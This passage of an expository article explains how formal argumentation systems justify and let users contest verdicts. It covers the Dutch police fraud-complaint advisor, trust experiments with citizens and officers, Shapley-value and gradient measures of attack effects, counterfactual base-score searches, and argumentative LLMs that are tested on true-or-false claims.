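| Task | Semantics | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
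| Check that a set is admissible | admissible | polynomial time |
| Check that a set is a strong explanation | grounded | coNP-complete |
| Check that a set is a strong explanation | admissible | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check that a set explains a rejection | admissible | coNP-complete |
| Decide whether k arguments or fewer can explain a rejection | admissible | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Decide whether removing k arguments or fewer restores acceptance | admissible | NP-complete |

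Polynomial time means, roughly, that the work stays manageable as the graph grows. For an NP-complete problem, a program can quickly confirm a "yes" answer given the right evidence, but no known method always finds that evidence quickly. For a coNP-complete problem, one counterexample proves the answer is "no", but ruling out every counterexample may take very long. The classes marked with a 2 are believed to be harder still because they nest one such search inside another. Saribatur and colleagues suspected that finding small explanations of a rejection belonged in these harder classes, and Niskanen and Järvisalo proved it. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (2024) likewise reports that verifying its what-if explanations is provably harder than the corresponding standard problem.

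Saribatur and colleagues tried their program on 211 graphs from a 2019 solver competition, with 7 to 10,000 arguments each and a limit of 15 minutes per graph. Depending on the kind of explanation and the semantics, the program found a provably smallest explanation for about 50 to 95 graphs. None of these explanations had more than six elements, so the researchers concluded that the parts of a graph needed to see a rejection are rather small.

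Niskanen and Järvisalo recast the task as finding the smallest contradictory group in a set of logical conditions, for which efficient programs already existed. With a limit of half an hour per graph, they solved more than 80 per cent of 211 graphs from the same competition. Under the same limit, the earlier method solved about 40 per cent for explanations made of arguments and about 20 per cent for those made of attacks. Some smallest explanations had more than 4,000 elements, so the ones found earlier were short partly because the earlier program could solve only certain graphs. However, all the explanations with more than 50 elements came from a single family of artificial graphs. Diagnoses were so much easier to find that Niskanen and Järvisalo needed harder graphs to test this task properly.

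A set from which no argument can be dropped is much easier to find than the smallest set. Ulbricht and Wallner give a fast check for admissible sets, which removes one argument, then removes any that have lost their defence, and tests whether the claim is still there. A program could repeat this check to shorten the grounded extension {a, c, d, f}. It ends with {a, d, f} if it tries to remove c first, and with {a, c, f} if it tries d first. The order in which the arguments are stored could therefore decide which explanation a person sees.

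### Whether shorter is better

Counting arguments is one way to make that choice less arbitrary, but it doesn't account for how good the arguments are. In one of Borg and Bex's examples, a claim has a single attacker and two minimal defences. One is an argument that defends itself against its own attacker, and the other is an argument that needs a second argument to defend it. By count, the first is the better choice, but each defence depends on a pair of arguments that attack each other, so the first is no better supported. In the software debate, {c, f} and {d, f} are the same size, so counting gives no basis for choosing between them.

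The choice matters to an engineer who knows that d is false because the change can reach the payment module. If the system shows {c, f}, the engineer sees nothing to object to, and d stays in the graph. If a colleague later defeats c, d is the only remaining answer to b, and the verdict depends on a false argument. The system could then show {d, f}, but only if somebody looks again. An operator who wanted a verdict to stand could also show each reader the set that reader is least able to check.

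Showing every minimal set would avoid having to choose one, but the list can grow very long. If a claim faces ten objections, and each has two independent replies that nobody disputes, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sufficient sets, and no single reply is necessary. The challenger's list has only ten pairs of replies, and defeating both replies in any pair overturns the verdict. For the software debate, "f, and either c or d" shows both lines of defence and takes no more space than a dispute tree.

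A gradual semantics changes which sets of arguments are sufficient. With a base score of 0.8 for a, DF-QuAD accepts the claim only if c, d and f are all present, so the only sufficient set is {c, d, f}. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón, 2025) develops sufficient, necessary and counterfactual explanations for gradual semantics. These explanations show why the ranking of certain arguments changed after someone updated the graph, which is close to what a person wants to know after contesting a verdict.

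### Why this and not that

Letting readers name the alternative they have in mind can also shorten an explanation. People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened rather than something else. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (Borg and Bex, 2021) bases its definition of an explanation on this contrast. It calls the accepted argument the *fact* and the rejected alternative the *foil*. The explanation consists of the arguments that help both to get the fact accepted and to get the foil rejected.

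In the software debate, c, d and f defend a. If the reader asks why the system accepted a rather than b, the foil is b. The undefeated attackers of b are c and d, so the answer is {c, d}, which leaves out f because it has no bearing on the question. If the foil is e, the answer is {f}.

The definition requires that no extension contain both arguments and that one attack the other, directly or indirectly, so "why a rather than f?" has no contrastive answer here. If the fact and the foil have no explaining arguments in common, the definition returns their two separate explanations side by side, which Borg and Bex regard as adding nothing. There may also be more than one answer when the semantics allows several extensions.

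When a reader does not name a foil, Borg and Bex suggest that the system can use all the direct attackers of the fact, which the graph already records. For a, these are b and e, and the answer becomes {c, d, f}, which is every argument that defends the claim. A contrastive answer is therefore shorter only because the reader asks a narrower question. It is also not necessarily minimal, which helps in this debate because the engineer who doubts the reply to b sees both c and d, including the false one.

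## The Netherlands Police complaint system and its tests with citizens

Since September 2019 the Netherlands Police has used formal argumentation on its website to advise people who suspect fraud in an online sale. *Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-based Inquiry* (Odekerken, Borg and Bex, 2020) puts the number of such complaints at 40,000 a year. By late 2023 hundreds of people were using the system every day, and researchers had begun to test how citizens react to its explanations.

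As *Arguing with incomplete information* (Odekerken, 2024) explains, Dutch law defines fraud as misleading someone through false contact details, deceptive tricks or an accumulation of lies, and police analysts decide whether a complaint fits this definition. The police's web form was inflexible and left out a lot of information, so the analysts often had to ask the complainant further questions. The system was meant to ease this problem, and Odekerken wanted it to explain its advice and to withhold advice when it had too little information. The grounded rule suits the second aim because it accepts neither side of an unresolved conflict.

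### From a complaint to an argument

The system uses ASPIC+, a formalism in which arguments consist of facts and rules. Its *defeasible* rules have the form "if these premises hold, then usually this conclusion follows". A chain of such rules makes an argument, and an argument can attack another by contradicting one of its conclusions. According to Odekerken's chapter in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023), the system has 43 defeasible rules, 30 facts it can ask about, and seven topics, which are the conclusions it has to settle.

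An example graph in *Argumentation-driven Information Extraction for Online Crime Reports*, by Schraagen, Testerink and colleagues (2018), shows what the rules look like:

1. If the product has not arrived and the buyer has waited, the seller did not send it.
2. If the seller gave a false location, there was deception.
3. If the website is false, there was deception.
4. If the buyer paid, the seller did not send the product and there was deception, it is fraud.

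A simplified rule set by Odekerken and colleagues also contains an argument against fraud, which applies when the web shop is a trusted one.

The complaint starts as free text. The system searches it for known facts with regular expressions, which are fixed patterns of characters, and then asks for missing facts in a chat window. Odekerken's example is Tom, who ordered a tuba from a professional-looking website, paid for it and never received it. Suppose the system finds in his text that he paid and that nothing arrived. With the four rules and the exception for trusted shops, his complaint could go like this:

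| New fact | Result | Could another fact change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid, nothing arrived | No argument for fraud yet | Yes |
| Tom has waited long enough | The seller did not send the tuba | Yes |
| The seller gave a false location | Deception, and therefore fraud | Yes, if the shop is trusted |
| The shop is not trusted | Fraud | No |

The system never asks whether the website is false, because the false location has already established deception. If Tom had not waited long enough, the system would have stopped after the first question, because rule 1 would fail and therefore so would rule 4. If the shop were trusted, the arguments for and against fraud would attack each other, and the grounded rule would accept neither.

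### When the questions stop

Odekerken and colleagues call a claim *stable* when no further answer can change its status. They distinguish four statuses:

- *unsatisfiable*: there is no argument for the claim;
- *defended*: the grounded extension contains an argument for it;
- *out*: there are arguments for it, but accepted arguments attack all of them;
- *blocked*: there are arguments for it, none of them accepted, and at least one has no accepted attacker.

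A claim is stable if it has the same status in every consistent set of facts that the system could reach by adding answers to the facts it already has. While any of the seven topics is unstable, the system looks for facts that could help make one stable, and asks about the one that comes first in an order police experts fixed in advance. The conversation ends when all seven topics are stable.

Checking every possible set of answers would be slow, since 30 true-or-false facts allow more than a billion combinations, and Odekerken and colleagues proved that detecting stability is coNP-hard. They use a fast approximation that never wrongly reports stability but sometimes fails to detect it. At worst, Tom answers a question he could have skipped. For a public service, this is better than stopping too early, which could mean giving the wrong advice.

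The guarantee covers only the addition of facts on the system's list to those already known. A kind of trick that nobody anticipated therefore has no effect, and corrections to known facts are not covered. If the text search misread Tom's story and recorded that the tuba had arrived, the advice could be stable but wrong. Advice may also change as time passes, so a buyer who has waited three days may get a stable "no" today and a "yes" next week.

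### What a citizen learns and can dispute

The system advises people whether to report and gives a reason when it advises against it. Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police* mentions two such reasons: the police system lists the web shop as trustworthy, or the person has not yet waited long enough.

Tom can contest the second reason by showing that he has waited longer. The design treats users' feedback as updates to the facts, so he cannot add an exception or argue that one of the 43 rules is wrong. A mistake in a recorded fact has to be corrected at the source rather than argued against, because Odekerken and colleagues do not allow attacks on arguments that consist of a single observation.

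The trusted list is harder to contest. Analysts add shops to it after a separate investigation. Odekerken says that no legal rules govern this investigation and that analysts rely on their experience and earlier cases. If they misjudged a shop, "this shop is on the trusted list" would be a faithful explanation of the system's advice, but the advice would still be bad. Tom would know which fact had decided his case, but he would probably have little evidence about the shop beyond his missing tuba.

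A citizen whom the system advises not to file a report can still file one. Under the system's original explanations, 72 per cent of people given this advice reported anyway. Esther Nieuwenhuizen, a doctoral researcher at Utrecht, then rewrote all the advice against reporting to give the specific reason. In an experiment with such reasons, only 9.4 per cent went on to report. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the first comes from people with real complaints and the second from participants in a study, and Nieuwenhuizen was waiting to see whether the effect would hold in practice.

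Whether such a fall would be good depends on how often the advice is wrong. If both rates applied to 100 people whom the system had wrongly told not to report, 72 would still report under the old explanations but only about nine under the new ones, and the other 91 complaints would never reach an analyst. The advice seems to matter mainly when citizens decide whether to report. ALGOPOL (2023), the Utrecht project on police algorithms to which this research belongs, found that police employees valued how the tool structured information but considered its advice irrelevant to their own work.

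### Two experiments on trust

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports two representative survey experiments with a mock version of the system. The first, with 717 participants, tested a *procedural* explanation of how the system works, a *rationale* for the particular recommendation, and the two combined. The second, with 1,005 participants, tested a *directive* explanation, which gives specific instructions for getting the outcome a person wants. The researchers measured what participants believed about the system, what they intended to do and what they did.

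Every kind of explanation increased trust, and in the first experiment explanations also made people more likely to follow the recommendation. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations*, a conference abstract by Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues on the same 1,722 participants, describes the increase in the first experiment as major, with limited variation between types of explanation. It calls the effect of the directive explanation limited but real. ALGOPOL (2021), an earlier account, distinguished more sharply between types, reporting a substantial effect for specific reasons and only a small one for procedural information.

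The 2025 paper suggests that people may trust the system more because they see the government making an effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. If so, a vague or irrelevant explanation might raise trust about as much as a good one, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that explanations will help people check the advice.

The experiments could not settle this, because according to the conference abstract every participant received exactly the same recommendation. Imagine two kinds of explanation. With the first, the share of people who follow the advice rises from 40 to 80 per cent, whether the advice is right or wrong. With the second, it rises from 40 to 80 per cent when the advice is right and falls from 40 to 20 per cent when it is wrong. Only the second helps people to tell good advice from bad, but if everybody receives the same correct recommendation, both produce the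 same data. A test would have to include right and wrong recommendations and compare the effect of the explanation on each. (Later experiments with argument graphs do this to measure over-trust.)

The result still has some use, since the samples were large and a police force that wants people to accept sound advice has good reason to explain it. But until a study varies the quality of the advice, the increase in trust shows only that explanations persuade people.

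### Officers who already have an opinion

Police officers responded differently in the experiment reported in *Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023). The 124 officers read up to three scenarios, a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose one of two locations from which to help close off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted the escape routes and recommended a location. This mock system was unrelated to the fraud rules and to ASPIC+.

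Selten and colleagues varied two things at random. The recommended location either matched what officers would normally expect or went against it, and the recommendation came with or without an explanation. Interviews with officers had established which location they would expect. After a cash machine robbery, for instance, they expected the suspects to flee by car along the motorway. The officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7, which gave 294 ratings with these averages:

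| Recommended location | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Against officers' expectations | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| As officers expected | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted recommendations that agreed with their own judgement about 0.38 points more, a statistically significant difference. The explanations had no significant effect on trust. The confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.13 points to a gain of 0.40, so a small benefit remains possible, as Selten and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the apparent gain comes from the unexpected recommendations, where an explanation would be most useful, but the explanations' effect did not differ significantly between expected and unexpected recommendations.

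Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to choose the recommended location. Each additional point of trust was associated with about 28 per cent higher odds of choosing it, although the interval only just excludes no effect. This is weak evidence that the officers relied on the system, because an officer who already favours the motorway will both trust the advice to go there and go there. A comparison with officers who received no recommendation would have helped. The experiment included such a group, but Selten and colleagues left it out of the analysis because they could not use it to test their registered hypotheses.

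They conclude that officers do not follow AI systems blindly and can correct some faulty recommendations, but will probably miss errors that agree with their own biases. The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first, because the study sorted locations by whether officers expected them, and an unexpected location is not necessarily a bad one. An officer who distrusts such a location may be catching an error or rejecting good advice.

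The two studies used different tasks and systems, and the officer sample was much smaller, so expertise may not explain the contrast. It is a plausible explanation, because most citizens have no settled view of what counts as fraud, while officers have years of experience with fleeing suspects. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared retired police officers with lay people in a single study of predictive policing. Combining text and visual explanations increased the officers' stated trust but did not improve their decisions, and no form of explanation helped either group to trust the system appropriately.

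### How close the tested explanations come to the real ones

The argumentation engine can produce more explanations than the participants saw. In an earlier volume of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mumford and colleagues, 2022), Odekerken proposes a different explanation for each of the system's tasks. A set of accepted arguments can explain the current advice. A smallest set of settled uncertainties can explain why the advice is final. The system can explain why a question matters by showing two versions of the case that differ only in the answer and lead to different results.

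The rationale explanations most closely resemble the first of these, but they give only its decisive reason, not the whole argument. "You have not waited long enough" is the premise missing from rule 1. Without that premise there is no argument for fraud to attack, so methods that explain a rejection by its attackers would find none, and the reason has to come from the rules. A directive explanation such as "report again if nothing has arrived by next week" is close to Odekerken's two versions of a case. The procedural explanation describes the system in general, so it has no counterpart in an individual argument graph.

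In the officer experiment, Selten and colleagues wrote the explanations with help from police officers. One explanation was that the AI recommended a location because robbery suspects often flee via the motorway. The researchers intended their explanations to be contrastive, but this one gives a reason for the recommended location without explaining what is wrong with the other.

None of these types of explanation sets out objections and replies step by step, as a dispute tree does. This would matter most to someone whose complaint is blocked, with one argument for fraud and another, from the trusted list, against it. If the only reason given were "the shop is on the list", the explanation would leave out the argument the system had found in the complainant's favour.

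## Measuring and changing the effect of a single attack

A single missing premise can explain the police system's advice, but a numerical strength is harder to explain. In the software debate, DF-QuAD gives the claim a final strength of 0.525, and all five attacks in the graph contribute to that figure. To understand why the claim only just passed, an engineer needs to know how much each attack contributes.

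### Weights and removals

Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, use graphs in which every attack and support has an *edge weight* between 0 and 1. The rule multiplies an attacker's strength by the weight of its attack before combining it with the others. For DF-QuAD in a graph with only attacks, this gives

final strength = base score × (1 − w₁v₁)(1 − w₂v₂)…

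where v₁ is the strength of the first attacker and w₁ the weight of its attack. If every weight is 1, the result is the same as before. A weight of 0 has the same effect as deleting the attack. Yin and colleagues treat a base score as the prior belief in an argument and a weight as its relevance. An engineer may be sure that somebody tested payments by hand, and so give c a high base score, but think that this does little to answer b, and so give the attack of c on b a low weight.

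The simplest way to measure an attack's effect is to set its weight to 0 and run the rule again. The table shows the results for the software debate, where a has a base score of 0.8, the other arguments each have 0.5, and all weights start at 1.

| Attack removed | Final strength of a | DF-QuAD verdict | Grounded verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.525 | accepted | accepted |
| f on e | 0.35 | rejected | rejected |
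| c on b | 0.45 | rejected | accepted |
| d on b | 0.45 | rejected | accepted |
| c on b and d on b | 0.30 | rejected | rejected |

Under DF-QuAD, removing any one of the three replies overturns the verdict, whereas the grounded rule can spare either c or d.

The effects of single attacks do not add up. Removing only c's attack on b lowers the claim's strength by 0.075, as does removing only d's. Removing both lowers it by 0.225, not 0.15. The strength of b is 0.125 with both attacks in place, 0.25 with one and 0.5 with neither, so the second removal lowers the claim's strength by twice as much as the first.

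Under the quadratic energy rule, removing both attacks on b has a smaller effect than the sum of the separate removals. The claim's strength falls from 0.562 to 0.488 without the attack of c on b, and to 0.442 without either attack on b. The combined loss is 0.120, while the separate losses add up to 0.149. Removing the attack of f on e, the most damaging single removal under DF-QuAD, leaves the claim at 0.512 and still accepted. Which reply matters most therefore depends on the rule, as does whether the claim is still accepted without f's attack.

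Because single effects can mislead in this way, *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström et al., 2025) defines measures for the joint contribution of a set of arguments.

### Gradients and Shapley values

Removing an attack shows what happens if it fails completely. Often a person only thinks that an attack deserves somewhat less weight. The *gradient* suits that case because it is the rate at which the claim's strength changes when the attack's weight changes very slightly. A positive gradient means that giving the attack more weight strengthens the claim.

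In the software debate, DF-QuAD's gradients are the same size as the removal effects, 0.175 for the attack of f on e and 0.075 for each attack on b. They match because the claim's strength changes linearly as any one of these weights goes from 0 to 1. Under quadratic energy it changes nonlinearly, and the two measures rank the attacks differently. The gradient is larger for f's attack on e (0.082) than for c's attack on b (0.064), but removing f's attack lowers the claim's strength by only 0.050, while removing c's lowers it by 0.075. The gradients are more useful to an engineer with a small doubt about each reply, and the removal effects are more useful to one who expects to refute a reply outright.

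Neither measure divides up the total change in the claim's strength. For that, Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024), in *Explaining Arguments’ Strength*, use the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory and was designed to divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the attacks and supports. Start with the arguments but no links, add the links one at a time in some order, and note how much the claim's strength changes when each link arrives. The Shapley value of a link is its average change over all possible orders. As a formula, for a link r in a graph with n links,

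φ(r) = Σ [(n − |S| − 1)! |S|! / n!] × [σ(S with r) − σ(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of other links, |S| is the number of links in S, and σ(S) is the claim's strength when only the links in S are present.

The five attacks in the software debate can arrive in 120 orders. Under DF-QuAD they have these values:

| Attack | Effect by removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| e on a | −0.175 | −0.2675 |
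| b on a | −0.075 | −0.2008 |
| f on e | +0.175 | +0.0867 |
| c on b | +0.075 | +0.0533 |
| d on b | +0.075 | +0.0533 |
| Total | +0.075 | −0.2750 |

The debate lowered the claim's strength from 0.8 to 0.525, and the Shapley values add up to this fall of 0.275. The removal effects add up to a gain of 0.075, which doesn't match the actual change. Replies have smaller Shapley values because a reply added before the objection it answers has no effect on the claim at that point.

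Shapley values are therefore good for dividing up responsibility but poor for predicting the effect of a contestation. Subtracting 0.0533 from 0.525 gives about 0.47 for the claim without the attack of c on b, but the claim would actually be at 0.45.

They also take a lot of computation, since the number of sets doubles with each added link. Yin, Potyka and Toni estimate them from random samples instead. In their fraud-detection graph with 47 links, the claim of fraud scored about 0.254, below the 0.5 it needed. 29 links raised the score and 18 lowered it, and one direct attack accounted for −0.456. In their tests, the estimates usually settled after a few hundred samples.

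*Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) compares measures of this kind against properties one might expect of them, and none has all the properties. So "the effect of this attack" has no single correct value, and an explanation should name the measure it uses. The same choice arises when explaining why one claim ended up stronger than another. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) offers measures for this based on removal, gradients and Shapley values.

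### Following an attack to the claim

An *attack path* is a chain of attacks from an argument to the claim. The path from c through b to a has two attacks. A path with an even number of attacks helps the claim, and one with an odd number hurts it. If only one path leads from a link to the claim, all three measures satisfy this rule under the usual semantics.

With several paths, the rule can fail. Suppose that b has a base score of 1 and is the only objection to a, and that a new argument k attacks both: "engineers tested payments by hand, but found a fault". If k has strength 0, b reduces a to 0. If k has strength 0.5, a rises to 0.2. If k has strength 1, it defeats both b and a, so a falls back to 0. Strengthening k can therefore raise or lower the strength of a, depending on how strong k already is.

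Yin, Potyka and Toni add up Shapley values along each path to find out how an argument affects the claim. They asked ChatGPT to argue about whether children easily learn a foreign language well. One objection, that children lack the necessary cognitive maturity, attacked the claim directly and also attacked an argument about immersion that supported the claim. The Shapley values summed to −0.108 along the direct path and +0.088 along the path through immersion.

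The objection weakens an argument in the claim's favour, so along that path it can only harm the claim. The sum is still positive because it includes the support that the immersion argument itself gives to the claim. In the software debate, the values from c through b to a add up to a negative number, about −0.148, although c helps the claim. Counting the attacks on a path is a better guide to the effect of its first argument than adding up the values.

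Čyras, Kampik and Weng also use the measures in quantitative dispute trees, to decide which arguments belong to the proponent and which to the opponent. They intend such a tree to establish whether the debate raised or lowered the claim's strength. The debate lowered the software claim's strength from 0.8 to 0.525, but knowing that it fell does not explain why the claim still passed the threshold.

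### Finding weights that give a chosen result

The measurements so far give the effect of a known change. Yin and colleagues' *contestability problem* is the reverse, which is to find edge weights that give a claim a desired strength.

Sometimes no choice of weights gives a claim the desired strength. In the software debate, a is weakest when both attacks on it have full weight and every reply has a weight of 0, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. Its highest strength is 0.8, with no attacks. Yin and colleagues prove that every value in between is also attainable, because the strength changes continuously with the weights. If a's base score is 0.5 instead, the range is 0.125 to 0.5, so no choice of weights can raise the claim above the threshold. Somebody would have to raise its base score or add a supporting argument.

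Yin and colleagues' example of a film recommendation seems to run into the same limit. The film is rated 0.827, and a user would prefer 0.3. Acting and themes support the rating, and writing attacks it with a strength of only 0.02. By the example's figures, cutting both supports and giving the attack full weight would still leave the rating at about 0.78 or higher, so the user's complaint would have to be about the base scores.

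When a solution exists, their algorithm looks for it in four steps:

1. Increase each weight by 0.00001 in turn and rerun the rule, to estimate the gradients.
2. Move all the weights a little in the direction that brings the claim closer to the target, moving those with larger gradients further.
3. Reset any weight that has gone below 0 or above 1 to that limit.
4. Repeat until the claim is within 0.01 of the target, or stop after 1,000 rounds and try again from different weights.

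Suppose someone wants the software claim at 0.45. Repeating small steps of this kind until the claim reaches that value lowers the weight of f's attack on e to about 0.69 and the weights of both attacks on b to about 0.86. Setting the weight of c's attack on b to 0 would also give 0.45, as would lowering only the weight of f's attack on e, to 0.57. These solutions correspond to quite different opinions about the debate. The algorithm's solution puts most of the doubt on the reply about the outage, whether or not anyone objects to that reply.

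Yin and colleagues tested the algorithm on random graphs with 10 to 100 arguments, 100 graphs of each size, under three gradual rules. It reached the target every time, in at most four attempts and in less than 1.5 seconds on average. It also succeeded on denser graphs shaped like small neural networks, with up to 904 links, where the slowest setting averaged 12.5 seconds. The target was always the midpoint of the attainable range, so a solution was certain to exist. Yin and colleagues did not test whether anyone would recognise the new weights as their own view, and they left user studies to future work.

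### Changing the base scores instead

Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024), in *CE-QArg*, keep the links fixed and look for new base scores. They call the result a *counterfactual explanation*. The goal can be an exact strength, a strength within a small margin of the target, or any strength on the right side of a threshold.

Their example is a loan application with a base score of 0.5:

| Argument | Base score | Role |
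|---|---|---|
| High salary | 0.3 | supports approval |
| Risk of layoffs | 0.7 | attacks "high salary" |
| Poor credit score | 0.6 | attacks approval |
| Many late payments | 0.4 | supports "poor credit score" |

Under DF-QuAD, the application ends at 0.165, and the bank rejects it. "Poor credit score" has by far the largest Shapley value in magnitude, −0.34, but lowering its base score to 0 only raises the application to 0.345, which is still too low for approval. This is because the late payments still support that argument and bring its strength back up to 0.4. If the base score for late payments is also 0, the application reaches 0.545 and the bank approves it. A counterfactual explanation would include both changes.

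In a graph without cycles, the common rules always allow some set of base scores that gives the claim exactly the desired strength, but that solution may be useless. One can set the claim's base score to the desired strength and every other base score to 0, which Yin, Potyka and Toni call the *trivial counterfactual*. The other arguments then have no effect on the result. If setting the claim's base score directly is ruled out, there may be no solution, for example when nothing in the graph is connected to the claim.

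Their algorithm is designed to keep base scores close to their original values. It decides whether to raise or lower an argument's score by counting the attacks on each path to the claim, and tests the direction if the paths give different results. It makes larger changes to arguments closer to the claim. On random trees under quadratic energy, it reached the target with an average total change in base scores of 4.3, compared with 16.5 for a version without these two guides, and took 0.01 seconds instead of 1.5. On graphs with cycles it always succeeded, while the simpler version failed on 22 per cent. Small differences in base scores led to only small differences in the suggested changes, so similar loan applicants should get similar advice.

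In *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026) let the user specify which base scores may change and how some of the arguments should rank. An explanation is a set of changes that produces this ranking, and the best explanation has the smallest sum of changes. The user can also set a threshold by adding an unconnected argument with a base score of 0.5 and asking for the claim to rank below it.

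Restricting the changes makes it easier to see when there is no solution. Kampik and colleagues prove that there is none if two arguments are in the wrong order and no changeable score can affect either of them. The order of two arguments with the same attackers and supporters also can't be reversed unless at least one of their own base scores may change. There may also be no solution because the permitted changes are too weak. If a starts at 0.5 and only c and d may change, the most those changes can do is defeat b completely, which leaves a at 0.375 because of e.

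Their experiments used random layered graphs under DF-QuAD, with three or eight arguments to rank in the last layer. The search succeeded this often in the four graph designs:

| Base scores that could change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| First layer only | 0–3% |
| Intermediate layers only | 24–87% |
| All, including the arguments to rank | 99–100% |

The first layer holds the arguments that nothing attacks or supports, which in a real debate would often be the basic evidence. A person is most likely to have something specific to say about these arguments, but the search almost never found an answer by changing them. A failed search does not prove that there was no answer, since it may have stopped too early or got stuck. Success also depended on the rule. Under quadratic energy, changes to the first layer succeeded in 30 to 35 per cent of the graphs with three arguments to rank. When changes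 to the intermediate layers worked under DF-QuAD, they could be very large. In one design they averaged 0.39 per argument on a scale from 0 to 1, which amounts to rewriting much of the debate.

### Whether the change is justified

All three searches start from the verdict somebody wants, so a person who asks for 0.45 and receives a list of weights still needs reasons for adopting them. An engineer who lowers the weight of c because the hand tests skipped refunds already has a reason before seeing how the change affects the verdict. The list would be the same whether the person had spotted a mistake or was trying to stop a competitor's release, so Rago and colleagues' warning about manipulation applies here too.

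Asking for the smallest change does not solve the problem. These are the points at which changing one base score would push the software claim below 0.5:

| Argument | Base score now | Verdict changes at about |
|---|---|---|
| a, the claim | 0.8 | 0.762 |
| f, the outage had another cause | 0.5 | 0.429 |
| e, a similar change caused an outage | 0.5 | 0.571 |
| c, hand tests of payments | 0.5 | 0.333 |
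| d, the change cannot reach payments | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| b, the tests miss payments | 0.5 | 0.667 |

The smallest change is to trust the claim a little less from the start. This is also the least informative objection, because it ignores every argument in the debate. *CE-QArg* even gives the claim a higher priority than any other argument. Kampik and colleagues' method can prevent this objection by excluding the claim from the permitted changes. The next smallest changes concern the outage, but their size is no evidence that they are correct. The arithmetic does not establish any of the grounds that Freiesleben and colleagues accept for overturning a decision, such as false information or neglected evidence.

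The best reply is that the same table is useful to somebody who has no preferred verdict. It lists the judgments on which the verdict depends and how far off each can be before the verdict changes. An engineer with one free afternoon can see that the cause of the outage is worth checking before the hand tests. The table also gives a reason to doubt the verdict as a whole, which a reader who saw only "accepted" would miss. If an LLM chose 0.5 for f, and sensible people could as easily have chosen 0.4, the debate has not established that the change is safe.

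This reply works, but only for a narrower use than "contestability" suggests. The margins do not measure how likely each score is to be wrong. A thorough report on the outage might leave no doubt about f, while c rests on someone's memory. Each margin also covers a change to only one score. If c, d and f all drop from 0.5 to 0.45, the claim falls to 0.492 and the verdict changes, although none of those drops would change it alone. An argument that nobody has put forward has no margin, so the table has no row for the refunds that the hand testers skipped.

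So the search is safer for deciding what to check than what to change. An engineer who learns from it that f matters can read the outage report, give f the score that the report supports, and run the rule again. That score may well be higher than 0.5, in which case the challenge has strengthened the original verdict.

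## Argumentative LLMs and ArgEval, where users contest a verdict or a rule

Freedman and colleagues built a system for true-or-false claims, called an argumentative LLM, that accepts a user's corrections to scores and applies the rule again. The LLM writes the arguments on both sides, so the user who contests the verdict may be the first person to read them.

### How the system reaches a verdict

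The system works in three steps.

1. It prompts the LLM for one short argument for the claim and one against it. The LLM may decline if it finds no convincing argument. In a deeper version, the LLM also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of these two arguments, which makes seven arguments including the claim.
2. It prompts the LLM again to rate each argument from 0 to 100 per cent, according to how accurate the argument is and how well it supports or refutes its target. The ratings become the base scores. The claim either starts at a neutral 0.5 or gets a rating of its own.
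3. DF-QuAD gives the verdict, which is "true" above 0.5.

Suppose the claim is that ibuprofen is a good choice for a certain person's back pain, and it starts at 0.5. The supporting argument, that ibuprofen reduces inflammation as well as pain, has a score of 0.7. The attacking argument, that it can irritate the stomach, has a score of 0.6. The supporter is stronger by 0.1, so the claim gains a tenth of the score it lacks:

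0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.55

The verdict is "true". But the person once had a stomach ulcer, and raises the attacker's score to 0.8. Now the attacker is stronger by 0.1, and the claim loses a tenth of the score it has:

0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.45

The verdict becomes "false". With a neutral claim and one argument on each side, the rule only compares two numbers. When Freedman and colleagues replaced DF-QuAD with quadratic energy in this simplest setting, accuracy did not change for any model or set of claims.

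### How accurate the verdicts were

Freedman and colleagues published their accuracy tests in April 2025, using models from 2024 and earlier. They took three sets of 500 claims, each half true and half false. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim draws on medical board exams. For comparison, they also asked the models directly, asked them to reason step by step first (a method known as chain of thought), and asked for their confidence in the claim, counting anything above 50 per cent as "true". These are the average accuracies over seven models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o mini:

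| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| Chain of thought | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| Confidence in the claim alone | 72% | 65% | 59% |
| Two arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| Six arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 67% | 61% | 56% |
| Two arguments, LLM rates the claim | 74% | 66% | 58% |
| Six arguments, LLM rates the claim | 73% | 65% | 58% |

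Freedman and colleagues conclude that argumentative LLMs perform about as well as chain of thought while also giving a faithful explanation. That is fair for the versions in which the LLM rates the claim, but the neutral versions do clearly worse. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

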